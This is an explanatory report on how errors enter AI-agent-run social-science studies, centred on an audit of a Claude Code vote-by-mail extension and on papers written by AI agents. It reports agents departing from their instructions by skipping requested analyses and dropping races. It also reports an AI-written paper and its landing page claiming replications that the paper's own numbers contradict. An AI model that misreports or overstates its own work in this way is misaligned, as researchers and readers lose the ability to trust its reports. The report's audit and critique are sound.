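# How errors hide in AI-run social-science research, and how to check for them

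## How an AI agent carries a study from one request to a finished paper

In AI-run social-science research, a language model does most of the work that a scholar and a few assistants used to do. It plans the study, assembles the data, runs the statistics and writes up the result. The model works as an agent, which means it repeatedly writes and runs code, reads the output and chooses its next step. One complete execution, from the request to the returned result, is called a run. A run can last for hours with nobody watching, and the result usually looks finished. Evidence on whether it is also correct comes from audits, such as the hand check of an AI-written voting study, and from experiments that count how often unsupervised runs fail.

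Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, described one such run on 9 June 2026 in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He had early access to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. Much of his research depends on messy human answers to questions such as how innovative an idea is or why people like a book. Several researchers normally judge these answers one by one, then compare their judgments statistically to check whether the data are reliable. Language models can also make such judgments, but calibrating them against people has been difficult and expensive. Mollick asked Fable to solve this problem by writing a design document, which sets out the definitions, data, methods and outputs, and then carrying it out. The document was 19 pages long. The agent worked for nine and a half hours and produced Concord, software that takes in several datasets, calibrates human and AI judgments, and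 analyses the results.

This kind of calibration serves a statistical purpose. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) show in *Large Language Models* that when researchers use a model to measure a concept in text and then use that measurement in further analysis, they need a small validation sample to compare with the model's output. If the model makes more errors on some kinds of text than others, those errors carry over into the later estimates, even where its overall accuracy looks high. A fault in Concord could therefore affect any study that relied on it.

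Mollick spent about an hour checking the result of nine and a half hours of machine work. He found errors and omissions, "some as a result of the design I had asked for", and had the agent correct them. He expects that other bugs remain which he could not find quickly. He does not list the errors he found, or say whether he reviewed the nineteen-page design document before the agent began to carry it out. A person who reads the document first can remove a bad choice in a minute, but after execution that choice is in the code and everything the code has produced. This is one expert's account of a demonstration, so it gives no error rate.

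The same post mentions a social-science paper Fable produced from a single prompt and one piece of feedback. It was the most sophisticated Mollick had yet seen from an AI. The title page of *Verdicts, Not Evidence* (2026) lists "Claude 5 Fable" as author. The paper uses survey data Mollick had collected from creators on Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money to a project and pay only if the pledges reach a goal the creator has set. Its main claim is that reaching the goal affects creators' confidence, while the dollars raised affect their commitment, such as going full-time or hiring. The paper is a useful example because its appendices record what the agent planned and what it added later.

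### What happens during a run

A language model alone only produces text, so developers make an agent by putting a program around it. The model writes a command, such as a line of code that opens a data file. The program runs the command and adds the result, such as a table or an error message, to the text the model reads before it writes the next command. *Failing Faster, Learning Better* (Crabtree, Gonzalez-Rostani and Kim) describes this sequence as planning, tool use, evaluation and revision, and regards the feedback as the key difference between an agent and a single question and answer. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (Zhang, 2026) adds that agents are persistent. They can read and write files, run statistical software and carry their work from the literature review through to the manuscript.

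A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A run of many hours produces more text than fits, so agent software compacts the record by replacing older parts with a summary. The model loses any detail the summary leaves out, unless that detail is also saved in a file. Zhang's example system, scholar-skill, a plugin for Anthropic's tool Claude Code, guards against this by saving its log of literature searches to disk after every query. Fable also kept progress notes during another of Mollick's projects, an interactive map of how far a traveller can get from a given city in a given time.

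Fable also delegated work on that map. It launched other models, which Mollick believes were mostly the cheaper Claude Sonnet, to research travel times, and they returned more than 2,200 flights, along with rail schedules and road speeds by country. Meanwhile, the main agent wrote code, and it later launched more agents to verify that code. Each helper works in its own context window and returns a result, so the main agent does not automatically see how the helper reached it.

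Mollick had asked for real data, but he noticed that many remote places, including Greenland, had only estimated travel times. He told Fable to find the actual ones. This time it set up groups of agents that did the research and tested one another's results. The outcome impressed him, but he also wrote that the agent had made hundreds of small judgment calls that he didn't understand and had no chance to weigh in on.

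### Five stages and the choices in each

A quantitative study goes through a pipeline of five stages: question, design, data construction, estimation and written report. Zhang's system divides the same work into 18 phases, with 53 quality checks and five points where the pipeline stops if it doesn't meet a minimum standard. Zhang argues that every stage contains both work a researcher can delegate and work that needs human judgment, so no stage can safely be delegated in full. He offers this as a conceptual framework, not an empirical test. *Verdicts, Not Evidence* supports his argument at least in that each of its stages contains a choice that a knowledgeable person might have made differently.

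*Verdicts, Not Evidence* set out to determine whether creators who launched a campaign partly to test demand, 39% of the sample, respond more strongly to its outcome than other creators do. The data did not show that they do. The agent had given each of its three main hypotheses a 60% to 70% chance of being right, and to its credit, it reported plainly that they failed. The paper's headline finding, a comparison of dollars with goal attainment, answers a different question. According to an appendix, the agent devised this comparison after seeing earlier results, "in response to a reader's challenge" that the original null findings were of limited interest. A human comment, perhaps the one piece of feedback that Mollick mentions, therefore changed the paper's direction.

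The design stage turns a question into definitions and rules. In this study, the design was a pre-registration, a plan that researchers lock before they test anything so that they cannot fit it to the results. The plan defined the strength of a campaign's outcome as the logarithm of pledges divided by goal, specified the control variables and set a threshold for a diagnostic test. The lock and the draft are both dated 4 June 2026. The paper names no outside registry, so a reader cannot confirm from the paper alone that the plan came before the results.

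Data construction turns raw records into the table used for the statistics. The merged file held 9,322 projects, of which 8,781 had reached their goal. The agent kept those that had sought and raised at least $1,000 and whose survey respondent was the creator and had answered the question about motives, which left 8,036. Because some answers to other questions were missing, the main regression on confidence used 6,889. People had typed the number of employees as free text, and a set of parsing rules turned the entries into counts. Any such rule can be wrong, and the mistake carries into later stages. Crabtree and colleagues give the example of a team that studies a party's immigration rhetoric and discovers after six months, when the measure is already in the analysis and the charts, that its coding scheme mixes economic with cultural arguments.

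Estimation, the statistical step, involves four terms. The outcome is what the study is meant to explain. The treatment is the thing whose effect the study is meant to measure, such as a law, a training programme or a sum of money. The estimate is the number the analysis produces for that effect. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary by chance from one sample to another, and the usual 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

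The paper estimates that, among projects that raised the same amount of money, a goal 2.7 times smaller (one unit on the logarithmic scale) goes with 0.279 standard deviations more confidence. A standard deviation is the typical spread of the answers. The standard error is 0.031, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The corresponding estimate for commitment is −0.006, with the same standard error. The paper calls this "a precise zero", but the interval runs from about −0.07 to +0.05, so a small effect in either direction is still possible. No one randomly assigned creators their goals or pledges, so the landing page of *Verdicts, Not Evidence* labels the main estimates exploratory and associational. A standard error measures only uncertainty due to chance, so it does not grow when a definition is unsuitable or a line of code is wrong.

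When writing the report, the agent chooses which results to put first and how firmly to word them. The abstract opens with the comparison of dollars and goal attainment but doesn't use the word "exploratory", which appears only later in the text. A reader commenting on Mollick's One Useful Thing post shared a review of the paper by another model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The review recommended major revision, mainly because "the strongest claims are not the registered ones" and several central constructs were fragile. The reader considered these ordinary matters for peer review, but said they had not read the whole paper.

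### Difference-in-differences

Most policies reach only some places, and those places aren't chosen at random. To estimate a policy's effect, political scientists and economists often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that got the policy with the change over the same period in places that didn't.

In an invented example, County A starts mailing every voter a ballot between two elections, and its turnout rises from 50% to 56%. County B changes nothing, and its turnout rises from 60% to 62%. Comparing the two counties after the change would suggest that mail ballots lower turnout, since 56% is less than 62%. Looking at County A alone would suggest that they raise it by 6 points, but County B gained 2 points without them. Subtracting County B's gain from County A's gives an estimated effect of 6 − 2 = 4 points.

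With many counties and years, researchers get the same comparison from a regression:

Y = effect × treatment + county effect + year effect + error

Y is turnout in one county in one year. Treatment is 1 if the policy is in force and 0 otherwise. The county effect captures permanent differences between counties, and the year effect captures changes shared by all counties in a given year. In the example, the county effects are 50 and 60, the year effect is 0 at the first election and 2 at the second, and the policy effect is 4, so County A's turnout at the second election is 50 + 2 + 4 = 56. The error term is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. It is zero here because the equation fits all four turnout figures exactly, and for the same reason two counties and two years cannot yield a useful standard error.

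The calculation is simple, but justifying the assumption behind it is hard. This assumption, called parallel trends, is that without the policy, County A's turnout would have risen by the same 2 points as County B's. If County A also had a close race for governor that year and would have gained 5 points anyway, the true effect is 1 point, but the regression still returns 4. An identification strategy is the argument that a comparison measures a causal effect, and in this design it consists largely of reasons to believe in parallel trends. Agents can choose the method themselves. According to Zhang, scholar-skill selects from thirteen identification strategies, including difference-in-differences, before it generates the code and writes the argument for the methods section.

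### Where errors enter

A design error is a wrong or unsuitable choice in the design document, which correct code will then carry out. One example is comparing County A with County B when only one had a close race. *Verdicts, Not Evidence* may contain a design error in its measure of confidence. The survey asked creators whether they would succeed with another campaign "of similar size". Someone who had raised $50,000 and someone who had raised $5,000 would each have pictured a campaign on their own scale, so the question removed much of the influence of dollars from the answers. The finding that dollars do not raise confidence could come partly from that wording. The paper treats the wording as a strength, on the ground that it makes the missing dollar effect interpretable. A specialist could argue either side, and rerunning the code would not settle the question.

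An implementation error occurs when the plan is sound but the code doesn't follow it. Suppose the plan for the turnout study defines turnout as ballots divided by adult citizens, but the agent's code divides by registered voters. The results still look like turnout percentages, but the estimate might be 3 points instead of the 4 that the planned definition gives.

The replication table in *Verdicts, Not Evidence* may show a trace of such an error. The agent reran its main regressions on two random halves of the sample, using specifications that the paper describes as frozen. Halving a sample should make standard errors about 1.4 times larger, and most of them do grow by about that much. One, for example, rises from 0.031 in the full sample to 0.042 and 0.045 in the halves. But the standard error for the link between funding and confidence beyond 125% of the goal falls from 0.064 in the full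 sample to 0.046 and 0.050 in the halves. The most likely explanation is that those half-sample regressions used different control variables from the original, but confirming this would require the code.

A reporting error is a written claim that the computed results do not support. The same table contains a clearer example. The paper's headline finding is that confidence flattens out beyond 125% of the goal, and the text states that "both halves reproduce every headline coefficient". In one half, however, the slope in that region is 0.108 with a standard error of 0.046, more than two standard errors above zero. The landing page of *Verdicts, Not Evidence* likewise describes 548 held-out projects "on which the associations replicate", but the simple linear association between goal attainment and confidence falls from 0.279 to −0.019 in that group. The body of the paper discloses this failure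 and offers an explanation, but a visitor who reads only the landing page sees the stronger claim.

Any of these can be a silent error, one that causes no crash, warning or implausible number. A misspelt column name, by contrast, stops the program, and agents handle such errors well because the model receives the error message and repairs its code. If the plan didn't account for a close race in County A, or the code divides by the wrong population, the program still finishes and the model goes on to the next step with a plausible number. An estimated travel time to Greenland looks the same on a map as a scheduled one, and it took a person who wondered about Greenland to ask where the figure came from.

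## An AI-written voting study that was checked by hand

The surest way to check an agent's study is to redo it without the agent. In *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?*, Straus and Hall (2026) report what one of them found by doing this. Graham Straus is a doctoral student in political science at UCLA, and Andy Hall is a political economist at Stanford.

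On 3 January 2026, Hall released a paper that Claude Code had produced. It extended a 2020 study by Hall and three colleagues of universal vote-by-mail, a policy under which officials mail a ballot to every registered voter. Counties in California, Utah and Washington adopted the policy at different times, so the original study could use difference-in-differences on elections from 1996 to 2018. It found that the policy raised turnout by about two percentage points and gave neither party much of an advantage. Claude Code's task was to reproduce those results and then add the elections of 2020, 2022 and 2024. It finished in under an hour, and Hall says it cost about ten dollars. The audit doesn't name the model, but Hall's remarks from that month suggest it was Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model.

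### Who wrote the instructions

In *Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?*, Grossmann (2026) interviewed Hall about how he set up the run. Hall first gave the ordinary chat version of Claude the old paper and its published data and code, and asked for a plan that Claude Code could follow. The plan grew into a long instruction file that served as the design document. It listed data sources down to specific web addresses, described the analyses, named the Python packages to use, and divided the work into modules. The agent had to test each module before starting the next. Hall always adds a second file of standing rules, and the most important rule is never to report code as finished without testing it.

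Claude wrote the whole instruction file, and Hall had learned his prompting habits from ChatGPT, so he rejected some listeners' suspicion that such a detailed prompt must have taken as much work as the study. He did help make some decisions, such as adding analyses that were not in the 2020 study. He did not tell Grossmann whether he reviewed the file before the agent started. Once the agent was running, he did almost nothing except answer "yes, continue" at the end of each module. The file is in the project's public repository, which Hall lists on his GitHub profile, andybhall.

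### How Straus rebuilt the study

Hall writes in *The 100x Research Institution*, an essay from shortly after the audit, that Straus had not worked on the project before and used no AI. Straus followed the agent's instructions loosely, as if he were extending the paper himself. To find out when each California county changed its system, he searched for the word "adopt" in the election plans that counties publish through the Secretary of State. He took presidential returns from MIT's Election Data Lab and most other results from state websites. Utah's official files were awkward to use, so he copied that state's results from news outlets such as Politico.

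For each county and race, Straus recorded the total votes, the Democratic and Republican votes, and the number of citizens of voting age. This gave him 611 new county results, compared with 378 in the agent's data. He wrote his own code for the estimates and then read the agent's code line by line to find out why the two versions differed. Hall estimates that the extension alone would take a very skilled graduate student two full days.

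### What the agent got right

Hall reports in *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?* that the agent exactly reproduced all twelve coefficients in the original paper's two main tables. Straus got the same numbers with different software. In one part of the analysis, he and the agent both had 1,998 observations, while the published paper gives 1,881. Straus thinks this is because the programs treat singletons differently. A singleton is the only observation in its group, so the regression fits it perfectly and it doesn't affect the coefficient.

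The agent reproduced the results from the original study's finished dataset, so the match confirms only that the study's data and code produce its published numbers. It could not reveal a mistake made in building the dataset.

The new data were also mostly accurate. California made the change through the Voter's Choice Act, a 2016 law that lets counties choose to mail every voter a ballot and replace traditional polling places with vote centres and more drop-off sites. The agent correctly identified the first election under the Act for 29 of the 30 counties that joined. It recorded Imperial County as having joined by 2024, although the county did not vote to join until July 2025. Straus had made the same mistake because the state's website is confusing, and he corrected it only when he found a press release.

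Straus found no mistakes in the population counts, and every work the agent cited in its literature review exists. For elections in both datasets, the agent's figures for turnout and the Democratic share of the two-party vote each correlated above 0.999 with his. This is strong evidence that the agent copied election returns accurately. But the correlation would be just as high if the agent had left out half the elections, because it covers only those in both datasets.

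### Where the agent departed from its instructions

The agent collected no results for governor in Utah or Washington in 2020 or 2024, or for the Senate in 2024, although the original study used such races. This left out 204 county results. Hall told Grossmann that the instructions had clearly covered these races, which makes this an implementation error. It had little effect on the estimates, because every county in both states had universal vote-by-mail by 2020, so there were no longer policy differences between counties to study.

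One difference in the Utah data came from a judgment call. In the 2022 Senate race, Democrats backed the independent Evan McMullin instead of running their own candidate. The agent counted him as a Democrat, while Straus left the race out.

The agent also changed the definition of turnout used in the paper it was extending, basing it on votes cast for president. It never calculated turnout for 2022, when there was no presidential race, although it had the total votes and voting-age population it needed. These are implementation errors too, assuming the instruction file kept the original definition. The agent's turnout analysis had 1,492 observations and Straus's had 1,647. Of the extra 155, 97 are county results from 2022 and 58 are from California's 2021 vote on whether to recall its governor, which Straus chose to include.

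After the main extension, the instructions called for further analyses, starting with a comparison of vote-by-mail's effect in the original period and its effect after 2018. The agent skipped this and went on to compare groups of counties by when they had joined the Act. It also stopped allowing for each county's trend over time, although including those trends had changed the estimates in its main results. It was told to leave out 2020 as a robustness check but left out 2024 instead. Skipping the comparison and leaving out the wrong year are also implementation errors.

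The event study is harder to classify. An event study estimates a policy's effect separately for each election before and after a county adopts it. If the estimates before adoption are far from zero, the counties' outcomes were already diverging, and the parallel-trends assumption is in doubt. The agent's paper describes an event study restricted to California counties that eventually joined the Act, but the agent wrote elaborate code to include counties that never joined, and comments in the code describe this as the aim.

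The choice of counties determines the comparison. Using only eventual joiners compares early adopters with later ones, while including the other counties also compares adopters with counties that may differ from them in lasting ways. A reader of the paper would assume the first comparison, so the text contains a reporting error. If the instructions asked for that comparison, the code also contains an implementation error. Straus could not work out exactly what had happened, even though the analysis had reached its final form only after extra prompting.

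Straus and Hall found that the agent had not documented its data collection and related decisions in enough detail. They suspect this was partly because the prompt was not specific enough, and to that extent it is a design error. The missing documentation changed no estimate, but Straus had to infer from the code why the agent had used a particular source or dropped a particular set of races.

### What counted as universal vote-by-mail

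The most consequential error was in the definition of treatment. When Hall and his colleagues wrote the original study, the California counties with universal vote-by-mail were the ones that had joined the Voter's Choice Act, so they could use the date of joining as the date of treatment. During the pandemic, a state law, AB 860, guaranteed every voter a mail ballot for the 2020 general election. The legislature made this permanent in 2021, as Siegel (2026) recounts in *Evaluating the Impact of Universal Vote-by-Mail on Voter Turnout in California*. From 2020 on, even counties that had never joined the Act mailed every voter a ballot.

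The agent kept using the old rule. It recorded nearly half of California's 58 counties as having no universal vote-by-mail in 2024, although all of them had it. For the years after 2018, its analysis therefore compared counties that mailed everyone a ballot under the Act with counties that did so under state law. That comparison cannot measure the effect of mailing the ballots, though it might measure the effect of the Act's vote centres and drop-off sites.

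To see how much the definition mattered, Straus estimated everything twice, once with each definition. The figure that he and Hall regard as the main one comes from a regression with quadratic trends:

Democratic share = effect × treatment + county effect + state-year effect + a × year + b × year² + error

The numbers a and b are different for each county, so each county can follow its own curve over time. This matters because counties that adopted vote-by-mail were already becoming more Democratic, and a simple comparison counts some of that change as an effect of the policy. In the original data, the estimate falls from 0.029 without trends to 0.007 with quadratic trends. An estimate of 0.01 means one percentage point. The table gives standard errors in brackets.

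| Estimate | Original study, to 2018 | Agent, to 2024 | Straus, joining the Act | Straus, universal mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic share, no trends | 0.029 (0.011) | 0.024 (0.007) | 0.025 (0.007) | 0.027 (0.008) |
| Democratic share, quadratic trends | 0.007 (0.003) | 0.003 (0.003) | 0.004 (0.003) | 0.009 (0.004) |
| Turnout, no trends | 0.021 (0.009) | 0.026 (0.006) | 0.023 (0.005) | 0.022 (0.008) |
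| Turnout, quadratic trends | 0.021 (0.008) | 0.021 (0.006) | 0.017 (0.005) | 0.022 (0.008) |

With quadratic trends, the agent estimates an effect of 0.3 percentage points on the Democratic share. Straus got 0.4 points with the same definition, so the missing races, the wrong date for Imperial County and the other differences in the data together moved the result by about 0.1 points. Changing to the universal-mail definition moved it by another 0.5 points, to 0.9. The agent's confidence interval, about −0.3 to 0.9 points, includes zero, while the interval under the universal-mail definition, about 0.1 to 1.7 points, does not. An effect of 0.9 points is still small, but it could matter in a close election.

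The corrected definition also undermines the reason for extending the study. The state-year effect in the equation is a year effect estimated separately for each state. If every California county mails ballots in 2024 and this raises the Democratic share equally everywhere, the state-year effect absorbs the whole rise. The regression can detect an effect of treatment only when some counties in a state have the policy and others don't. That was last true of California in 2018, when five counties had joined the Act. Utah's last counties switched between 2018 and 2020, and Washington's had all switched by 2011. The original data therefore already contained all the direct comparisons. The later elections help only indirectly, for instance by adding information about each county's trend.

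Hall told Grossmann that the new data had given a tighter estimate, as he had hoped, but most of the added precision came from counting counties as untreated when they were not. With the agent's definition, the standard error for turnout without trends falls from 0.009 to 0.006. With the universal-mail definition, it is 0.008, barely lower than in 2020, and for the Democratic share with quadratic trends it rises slightly, from 0.003 to 0.004.

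The agent skipped a comparison of periods that might have exposed the problem. Straus ran it, and he must have used the agent's definition, because the other definition would have left no contrast for the regression to measure after 2018. With quadratic trends, the estimated effect on turnout is 2.3 points in the original period and 1.8 points lower afterwards, or about half a point. If both groups of counties were mailing ballots to everyone, the effect should be near zero. The effect on the Democratic share goes from +0.9 points to about −1.0, which the definition explains less well. The pandemic may have contributed to both changes, but a shift of this size would have given a careful reader reason to ask what had happened in California after 2018.

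This was a design error. Hall says the agent correctly applied "our definition" but failed to notice a conceptual problem with the instructions. It was also a silent error, because the estimate was close to the original one. The tests the agent ran after each module could not catch it, because they checked whether the code worked, and the code followed the plan. After 2020, the original rule no longer measured universal vote-by-mail, the paper's subject, though the agent's choice to keep it is defensible because keeping the original rule is a natural way to extend a study.

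### How Straus and Hall judged the result

Straus and Hall concluded that Claude Code had done "a remarkably good job" of extending the main results with very little oversight. They thought its small mistakes were the kind people also make. They found the errors in the new analyses significantly more severe, and said that agents still need expert supervision to produce accurate papers.

The evidence supports the praise for the data collection. The overall verdict is harder to accept because the executive summary does not list the treatment problem. It names the missing races as the most important error and gives 0.003 and 0.004 as the two estimates to compare. The 0.009 appears only in the body of the audit. Someone who read only the summary would learn that the agent and a careful human reached almost the same answer, but not that both used a definition the human considered doubtful.

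Hall discussed the new law with Grossmann a month later. He thought most research assistants would have missed it too, and that only an exceptional one would have raised it. He may be right, but the only human the audit can compare with the agent did notice the law. In his later essay on 100x research, Hall writes that Claude identified the election in which each county first adopted universal vote-by-mail. The audit contradicts this for the California counties that joined the Act after 2020. The agent had found when they joined, but they were already mailing ballots to every voter by then.

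Straus's version is also open to dispute. He counted a vote to recall California's Democratic governor as a Republican vote, which another researcher might not have done. The stars marking statistical significance in his comparison table also seem to follow two different rules. An estimate of 0.027 with a standard error of 0.008 has two stars, but it should have three according to the note below the table. He and Hall published within a week of the agent's paper and promised updates if they found more mistakes. An independent rebuild gives a second set of decisions to compare with the first, but someone still has to find out which is right where they differ.

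The audit covers one run on one paper, so it doesn't show how often agents make such errors. Hall called the task close to a best case, since the agent had a published method to copy and well-organised government data. He also gave other AI models the finished paper and general instructions to check it carefully. None found the missing races or the wrong date for Imperial County, although he had not yet tried many prompts.

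## Errors that are already in the design document

The most consequential error in the vote-by-mail study was the coding of California's counties. The error was in the plan, and the agent's code implemented it correctly. Many of the choices that determine a study's result are made in the design document, before any code runs. The table lists what such a document usually specifies, with entries for an invented study of mail ballots and turnout. An agent could program all of these entries as written even if they were unsuitable for the study.

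| What the document fixes | Entry in the invented study | Why it might not suit the question |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Every county in the state, 2010 to 2024 | The question is about first-time voters, and county totals cannot separate them |
| Variables | Turnout is votes for president divided by adult citizens | Elections without a presidential race drop out |
| Treatment coding | A county is treated from the year it adopts mail ballots | A state law makes the other counties mail ballots too |
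| Comparison group | Neighbouring counties | The neighbours opened new polling places that year |
| Exclusions | Counties with incomplete returns | Most of them are small and rural |
| Model | County effects and year effects | Adopting counties were already gaining turnout faster |
| Outputs | One average effect for the state | The policy raises turnout in cities and lowers it elsewhere |

Some of these choices have several defensible answers. Alizadeh, Margetts and colleagues, in *Toward Responsible AI Scientists for Social Science*, give the example of socioeconomic status, which researchers measure as personal income, family income, or a mixture of income, wealth, education and occupation. Each measure rests on a theory of what status is. They warn that a language model may draw a plausible analogy based on superficial similarities, and that the flaw could then enter a variable's definition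 unnoticed. They do not measure how often this happens.

A design document looks much like a pre-registration, but it is an instruction to an agent rather than a person's public commitment to readers. Nobody outside the project needs to see it, and the agent or its user can change it halfway through.

*Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of AI agents that designed three psychology studies, collected data online from 288 people and wrote the manuscripts. Before the system had access to the data, one agent wrote a pre-registration report that covered the hypotheses, variables, sampling, exclusion criteria, planned analyses and expected outcomes. Committing to a plan in advance does not make a badly chosen measure any better.

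### Matching the document and suiting the question

To check that code matches a design document, a reader compares the two. In the study by Wehr and colleagues, expert reviewers of one manuscript found confusing statements about a threshold, which was 70% in the pre-registration and 65% in the analysis. A reader can spot that mismatch without knowing any psychology, but judging whether 70% was a sensible threshold takes knowledge of the task, the participants and earlier research.

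*BeSpec* (2026) makes a similar distinction in software, between the written intent of a programming task (what its description states) and the true intent (what the task requires). Code can be coherent and well made and still solve a slightly different problem from the intended one.

Errors in a design document often come from something the user never specified. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) studied bugs in generated code and found that the code usually followed the overall prompt, but many failures came from details that were subtle or that the prompt had left open. The model had filled these gaps with plausible assumptions, for example by filtering out records that the user expected to keep. An agent that drafts a design document can do the same, and its assumptions then look like the researcher's decisions. For example, a line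 that excludes counties with fewer than 1,000 voters reads the same whether the researcher chose the cut-off or the agent made it up.

### What passing tests can show

Agents usually test their code, and a long list of passed tests is reassuring. But there is a simple argument that such tests cannot vindicate the design:

1. The agent writes the design document.
2. From that document, the agent writes the code and the tests of the code.
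3. Each test compares what the code does with what the document specifies.
4. Code that faithfully carries out a wrong document therefore passes.

Passing tests are evidence that the code matches the design document, but they would pass whether or not the document is right.

Tests derived from the design document miss a person's mistakes as easily as an agent's. It still matters who wrote the document, because a person who writes a definition has thought about it at least once, whereas a definition the agent supplied may reach the final paper without anyone having considered it.

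A derived test misses more when the agent sticks closely to the text. In an experiment in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 received only a ticket (a short written description of a programming task) and the outline of the function to be tested. Its tests raised no false alarms, and 96% of their expected values were correct. But they failed to trigger the bugs, because the model had restated the behaviour in the ticket without supplying the conditions the ticket left out. With a better prompt the model could list such conditions, but it still needed a person to get them right.

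Every test needs an expected output, and *Intent Formalization* (2026) treats even a single expected output as a statement of intent. If the design document defines turnout by votes for president, the expected values in tests derived from it will use that definition too. These tests are still worth running because they find implementation errors. *Intent Formalization* describes an experiment in which checks that language models wrote from plain-language descriptions caught one in eight real bugs from a collection of large Java projects.

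### A treatment effect cut in half

Suppose an agent's design document lists 20 counties as having mail ballots and 20 as not having them, and the agent compares turnout in the two groups. Without mail ballots, turnout would rise by 2 points everywhere. Mail ballots add 4 points, so turnout in the first group rises by 6.

However, the document is out of date, and 10 of the 20 counties in the second group also mailed ballots to everyone. Turnout rises by 6 points in those 10 and by 2 points in the others, an average of 4. The agent subtracts this average from the first group's 6-point rise and reports an effect of 2 points, when the true effect is 4.

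The general formula follows in one step. Let g be the gain without the policy, e the true effect, and m the share of supposedly untreated counties that in fact had the policy:

measured effect = (g + e) − (g + m × e) = e × (1 − m)

With e = 4 and m = 0.5, the measured effect is 2. The formula assumes that, without the policy, the mislabelled counties would have had the same gain as the other counties, and that they respond to the policy in the same way. If m is 1, as it was in California from 2020 on, the measured effect is zero however large the true one is. If, in addition, a share k of the counties labelled as treated never had the policy, the measured effect is the true effect times 1 − m − k.

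The agent's tests would all pass. One might check that every county on the document's list has a treatment value of 1 and every other county a 0, and another that turnout lies between 0% and 100%. For a more demanding test, the agent could create artificial data with a known effect of 4 points and check that the regression returns 4. This test would also pass, because the labels in the artificial data are correct.

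Rerunning the whole analysis on the same data gives the same estimate of 2. Adding more counties with the same share of wrong labels would shrink the standard error while the estimate settled around 2, which would only make the wrong estimate look more certain. If someone corrected the 10 labels by hand, the first test would fail because the treatment values would no longer match the document's list.

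### What the data can reveal

The argument about derived tests does not hold for every test in the document, because the results of some depend on facts that did not come from the agent. A pre-trend test, such as the event study in the vote-by-mail paper, may show that the groups were already diverging before the policy began, even if the agent planned and coded the test.

Such a test checks only the assumption it was built for. In the mail-ballot example, all 40 counties moved together before the policy, so the pre-trend test passes. Because of the wrong labels, the gains in the supposedly untreated counties form two clumps, one near 2 points and one near 6, which someone who plotted them might notice. In real data, chance variation makes the clumps harder to see. If the gains within each clump follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points or more, the two clumps merge into a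 single hump.

A visible sign of a problem also has to prompt a response. In the second study by the system that Wehr and colleagues describe, the agents treated two perfectly correlated measures as independent, so the statistics for one of them were missing. The manuscript went ahead anyway, and human reviewers pointed out the problem. For the third study, the agents calculated that they needed 566 participants. They had only 277 usable ones because all three studies drew on the same dataset, and the finished study reported negligible relationships.

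In the first study, the data also gave only partial support to two of the system's five pre-registered hypotheses, and none to the other three. Wehr and colleagues take this as evidence that the system did not bend its results to fit its expectations, which is reasonable. But a failed prediction does not show whether the theory was wrong or the measure was unsuitable. The study found no correlation between people's performance on a visual memory task and on a task that involved mentally rotating shapes. Its manuscript attributed this to the "reliability paradox": a task that produces the same strong effect in nearly everyone can be poor at telling people apart. If that is right, the tasks were a doubtful choice for comparing individuals, and part of the problem came from the human researchers, who had supplied them.

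### Whether the agent notices

An agent reads a great deal while it works and could come across a fact that contradicts its plan. Wehr and colleagues report that their system adapted when statistical models failed to converge, meaning the software could not settle on an estimate. The software gives a warning when that happens, but not when a definition is unsuitable.

Wehr and colleagues found that poor questions and conceptual errors from the planning stages carried through to later ones. The errors persisted through several rounds of verification, and explicit error checks seldom reversed them. This happened even though more than 50 agents took part at various stages and separate review agents assessed the research plan, the analysis and the manuscript. The models included Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-3 and OpenAI's o1. Wehr and colleagues think the likely cause is anchoring, a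 tendency, also found in people, to treat the first claims one meets as true and to revise them only weakly afterwards.

This is the most direct evidence that design errors can survive repeated checking by agents, but Wehr and colleagues do not count how many conceptual errors arose or how many the checks removed. Several of them work for Explore Science, which owns the system, though that would give them little reason to exaggerate this weakness. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

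The review agents were of some use. Wehr and colleagues removed the agent that reviewed the methods and reran a study three times. One run failed completely, and the remaining output contained fewer checks of the statistical models' assumptions, such as comparing the chosen model with alternatives.

### A second reader with outside sources

The argument about derived tests does not apply to a reader who checks the design document against facts about the world, because that check does not come from the document. Straus's rebuild of the vote-by-mail study worked this way. Whether another AI model can do the same depends on what it reads.

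Abdo and Brom (2026) studied a workflow for Claude Code, described in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, in which a separate AI reviewer checks each planning document against a fixed list of defects. In the four projects with surviving review reports, the reviewer's first check flagged 15 of 20 documents for at least one problem that the agent had to fix before delivering the document. All the projects were Abdo and Brom's own, and there was no control group. The count also doesn't show how many of the reported problems were real or how many the reviewer missed. Still, it suggests that first drafts of agents' plans often contain faults that a second reading can find.

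The reviewer in this workflow reads the document, its template and the earlier document it is based on. It can find a missing section or a contradiction, but it would probably miss a false assumption common to both documents. The agent checks facts separately while writing the specification, when it must confirm every technical claim against a source it has opened.

That rule would catch many wrong claims, but only if someone has written them down. In the mail-ballot example, the document lists the counties that adopted the policy. The coding rule is correct only if the other counties mailed no ballots, but the document may not state this. A reviewer could check every stated fact and still miss the error. To find it, someone would first have to write the assumption out as a claim and then look for evidence against it, such as a new state law.

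One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) asks a second model, GPT-5 Pro, to review tricky specifications and finds that this improves the plan "surprisingly often". This is one person's impression of software work, where the developer can soon find out whether the finished feature works. A researcher studying mail ballots can't check the result that way, because the true effect is unknown.

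### How carefully people read AI-written plans

The length of a plan is weaker evidence of care when an agent wrote it. Someone who writes nineteen pages by hand has to think about most of what goes into them, but an agent can produce the same length from a short prompt. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examined student software projects and found 27 prompts that asked an agent to write a specification, the shortest of which was four words long. Specifications committed by agents had a median length of 677 words, compared with 197 for those with no declared agent. They were also more likely to include acceptance criteria, the conditions that finished work must meet (91% against 73%). A reader who judged these specifications by length and completeness would trust the agents' versions more, including any that a student had requested in a few words.

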